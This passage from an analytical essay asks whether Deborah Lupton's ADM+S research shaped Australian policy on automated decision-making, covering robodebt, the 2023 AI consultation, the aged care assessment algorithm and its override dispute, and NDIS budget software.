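Lupton studies several issues that Australian governments debate when they try to regulate automated systems, such as health data and public trust, but there is little evidence that her research has shaped their decisions. Other members of the Centre, especially its legal scholars, have done most of its recorded policy work on AI, and the government hasn't always followed their advice.

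### From robodebt to relying on existing law

Much of the Australian debate goes back to robodebt. A royal commission delivered its final report on the scheme in July 2023, while the Department of Industry, Science and Resources was consulting the public on "safe and responsible AI". The department's discussion paper set out a way to sort AI systems by risk. Those with limited, reversible or brief effects would count as low risk, and those with very high impacts that were irreversible or systemic would count as high risk.

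In the Centre's response, *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that robodebt used basic technology that was many decades old and "definitely not AI", so a law about AI alone would have missed it. They also argued that losing a welfare payment can do lasting harm even though it looks reversible, because the person may have become homeless by the time the government restores the money. They supported the risk-based approach with reservations, because they thought it would work only if organisations faced real legal consequences for ignoring a risk.

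In 2024 the health department warned a Senate inquiry that AI can inherit bias from limited or skewed data, according to iTnews' *Dept of health and aged care warns of AI biases*. The department's review of the laws covering AI in healthcare produced a final report in March 2025, *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), from the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. The report's key themes include bias, consent and transparency, and people's understanding of AI. Lupton's research is relevant to the last of these, but anyone reviewing AI in healthcare would probably have chosen the same themes. It is unclear whether she responded to the department's consultation.

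By the end of 2025 the government intended to rely on existing law and avoid risk-based regulation, according to ADM+S. Unless it amends those laws, the gaps Weatherall and colleagues identified in 2023 will remain. People who thought an automated system had discriminated against them or misused their personal data generally had to complain to a regulator first, and regulators concentrated on settling individual complaints through mediation. A settlement may help one person without revealing that the system treats thousands of others the same way.

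The argument about new rules continued in 2026. In a speech on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the world had a chance to act earlier on AI than it had on social media. GetUp quotes the speech in its petition *Stop the Stitch Up*, which calls for a federal parliamentary inquiry into AI. In September, Digital Rights Watch told an inquiry into AI and data centres that Australia was underprepared for the problems the largest AI companies were already causing (*Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres*, 2026). An inquiry like this would be the obvious place to present the findings of Lupton's focus groups on the environmental costs of AI directly to policymakers.

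### Algorithms in aged care and disability

A fierce recent dispute is about aged care. In November 2025 the government introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool as part of Support at Home, its home care programme for older people. A trained assessor enters details of a person's health, mobility and circumstances into the tool, and an algorithm then assigns a funding classification (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). Assessors can no longer override the result. The government decided to remove that power in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

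The government says it wanted to distribute money more fairly, after the old system wrongly allocated more than $4 billion. If assessors treated similar people differently, removing their discretion could make funding more consistent. But without discretion, an assessor who sees that the tool has misjudged someone can't correct the result. More than 1,000 people had asked for a review by the time of a Senate committee hearing covered in AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*. The error rate can't be calculated from this number, because some of those people will have had a correct result and some people with a wrong one will never have complained.

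Official criticism grew during 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and a proper means of review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In June the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which suggests the standard process had served them badly. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the reasons Support at Home was not yet achieving its aims.

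The opposition responded with a bill to restore the override. According to the Aged Care Guide, it would let qualified assessors change the tool's result when they judged it to be wrong on clinical grounds. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the result was wrong could ask for a reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill, although Labor voted against it. The bill would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised instead that the government would design its own form of human oversight for contested decisions. The Senate also backed a Greens motion demanding that the government abolish the tool (Australian Physiotherapy Association's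 *APA welcomes Senate commitment to end automated decision-making in aged care*), but such a motion doesn't bind the government.

The dispute continued in November, when Weisenberger (2026) reported in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* that one in four Australians then going through an aged care assessment would never meet their assessor.

A similar argument concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disability. Under the older method, software helps produce a first plan, which an official then adjusts to the person. UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* criticises a planned change under which software would generate a budget from the results of a new assessment, and the official could only accept or reject it. The National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs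 the scheme, replies in *a new way of planning* that trained staff will always approve plans. Both accounts can be true, because staff can approve a budget without being able to change it.

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, a consultation on the planning rules from January to March 2026 drew responses from 1,518 people and organisations, many of whom wanted to know more about how the assessment and the budget calculation would work. In August the department (2026) said it would explain the calculation later in the year, after more testing, and publish drafts of all the new rules.

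Lupton does not appear to have taken part in either dispute. The Centre's closest links to them are through her colleagues. Jackie Leach Scully, another UNSW Chief Investigator, directs the institute that published the NDIS critique. The filmmaker Jeni Lee worked on the documentary *I Am Not a Number* with Georgia van Toorn, a researcher at the Centre, and activists from a group called RoboNDIS. The film became available on the public broadcaster SBS's streaming service in 2025.

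### The Centre's submission of August 2023

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the Centre's 57-page response to the government's consultation. Another 27 people contributed, including Leach Scully and Flora Salim from the UNSW node. Lupton was not among them, and neither the text nor the 178 footnotes appear to mention her research.

Lupton's subjects were relevant to the submission. It draws on the Centre's research into digital exclusion and mentions Sarah Pink's work on energy and digital technology. It also covers health, including automated therapy and hospitals' uncertainty about using AI for patient notes or treatment recommendations. Interviews about how patients handle such tools would have been useful here, but the contributors did not use Lupton's.

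The part of the submission closest to Lupton's interests is headed "No decisions about us without us". In it, Weatherall and colleagues argue that experts from government, industry and universities had dominated discussion of AI, and that communities can't easily trust technology that changes quickly and seems designed to find out everything about them. Involving people could make the technology less mysterious and steer it towards useful purposes, and involving those most at risk could expose problems before an organisation starts using a system. Weatherall and colleagues propose that the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, one of the Centre's partners, could bring citizens into decisions about AI in healthcare. They also admit that participation is difficult, since someone has to pay for it, explain the technology and find people who represent the community.

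This resembles Lupton's view that ordinary people's experience matters, but the idea may not have come from her. The submission's sources for it include guidelines from the OECD, an international body of mostly wealthy countries, and research by Anthony McCosker and colleagues with non-profit organisations. The proposal also goes further than Lupton's usual methods, such as interviews and focus groups, in which researchers find out what people think but participants gain no say over what a hospital or government department does.

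The submission is more sceptical of human oversight than much of the aged care debate. It describes a "human in the loop" (a person who checks or completes an automated decision) as often "more a symbol of good governance than a provably beneficial regulatory intervention". It warns that focusing on the person's final decision can distract attention from faults in the software. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* adds that people may defer to a computer's answer because it looks neutral, but it also argues for professional discretion and says that aged care assessors feel "handcuffed".

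An override would therefore help most when assessors have the time and confidence to disagree with the tool. The opposition's bill is also limited because its right of reassessment applies to one person at a time. Weatherall and colleagues had also asked for ways to challenge a whole system, because software can make the same mistake in every case.

### Briefings, advisory roles and citations

ADM+S lists 11 submissions for 2025. Lupton is not a named author of any of them, though one was submitted in the Centre's name. Weatherall, Terry Carney, Paul Henman and three others wrote the submission that most directly continued the robodebt debate, a response to the Attorney-General's Department on reforming automated decision-making. Kath Albury and four colleagues wrote the one closest to Lupton's field, for a Victorian inquiry into women's pain. Lupton had studied women's use of digital health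 technology before the Centre opened.

The list of briefings is more informative, because several were about health, yet Lupton, who leads the Health Focus Area, is not named anywhere in it. In 2025 members of the Australian Ad Observatory gave the federal health department evidence on advertising for infant and toddler formula. Albury advised the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on collecting data about women's sexual and reproductive health, and Kieran Hegarty advised South Australia's health department on digital inclusion. Two other researchers gave a webinar about Google-style AI summaries of search results for people who work in HIV organisations. The closest link to Lupton is Ash Watson, a member of her group, who presented research with McCosker to the mayor of Randwick and library representatives. Weatherall appears in well over a dozen entries, including meetings with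 the tax office and the competition regulator.

Lupton held two advisory roles, neither on AI. One was on an Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia expert working group on the impact of the social sciences. The other was with OzSAGE, an independent group that advises on COVID-19 policy. OzSAGE could have let her raise her concerns about pandemic surveillance, but there is no record of what she contributed.

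The policy citations don't include Lupton's work either. Most are to the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, which measures people's access to the internet and their ability to use and afford it. Government bodies cited it in reports on drought, telecommunications and Medicare, and the Inspector-General of Aged Care cited it in a 2025 review of the My Aged Care service. ADM+S (2026) counts the Australian Bureau of Statistics' adoption of the index among the Centre's main achievements. Part of the explanation is surely that an index gives officials a number they can compare between regions and years, which Lupton's interviews and artworks don't.

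These records cover only one submission from 2023 and the Centre's activities in 2025, so Lupton may have contributed to an inquiry in another year. A list of formal events would also miss a conversation with a patient group that later changed what the group asked for. The Consumers Health Forum or Health Consumers New South Wales, which worked with Lupton's team on a film, could have brought her findings into policy this way, but there is no documented case of either doing so.

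### What Lupton has said in public

In her public statements through the Centre and UNSW, Lupton mostly discusses what people should notice and rarely addresses what the law should be. Examples include her promise in October 2019 to watch new systems closely, her remarks on digital health data around the 2023 exhibition and her criticism of large AI companies in 2026. Her 2022 chapter on pandemic surveillance comes closest to an argument about governance, because it criticises what authorities did.

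None of these statements includes a proposal to change a specific law or strengthen a specific regulator. They also leave open whether an aged care assessor should be able to override an algorithm, which a minister would still have to decide.

Lupton's most direct work on governing health data was as a member of an international body, the *Lancet* and *Financial Times* Commission on governing health futures, which published its report in October 2021. The report called for "data solidarity", the idea that societies should share the benefits of health data fairly while protecting people from harm. Unlike most of Lupton's research at the Centre, it was explicitly policy advice. However, the commission addressed governments around the world and began before the Centre opened, so its report isn't evidence that Lupton's work at ADM+S influenced Australia.

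### Two ideas of influence

If we judge influence by citations and changed rules, the 2023 submission and the lists for 2025 don't support the claim that Lupton shaped the Australian debate. But citations are an imperfect measure even for her colleagues. The Centre says that the government cited its submission in the interim response to the 2023 consultation, but the government later turned away from the risk-based approach that the submission had partly supported. A parliamentary committee also cited the Centre's evidence in its 2025 report on public sector AI. These citations show that officials read the Centre's evidence, which no one can show for Lupton's, but they don't prove that it changed a decision.

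Defenders of work like Lupton's could reply that research often matters earlier, by changing which questions people ask. A committee that has read about patients' daily lives might ask who can't use a system, as well as whether it is accurate. This does happen but leaves few traces. The best evidence in Lupton's case is that the exhibition was taken to a policy summit, and there is no record that a policymaker asked a different question afterwards.

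The debate gives this second view little support. Lupton and her co-editors wanted *Everyday Automation* to move attention from scandals to ordinary use, but AAP, Healthed and the UNSW institute all put robodebt in their headlines about the recent disputes. Three headlines are a small sample, but they suggest that many Australians still explain automated decisions by referring to a scandal. Critics of the aged care tool do discuss everyday experience, such as an assessor's frustration, but they didn't need a sociologist to point it out because assessors and older people were already complaining.

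The evidence would be stronger if an official or a patient group said that Lupton's research had changed what they asked for. Such evidence could emerge from the new disability rules. In Rose and Lupton's interviews, autistic adults describe supports, such as soft toys, that a standard assessment could easily miss. If the department or a disability organisation used those findings to question what the budget software counts as a need, Lupton's work would have affected an automated decision that matters a great deal to disabled people.
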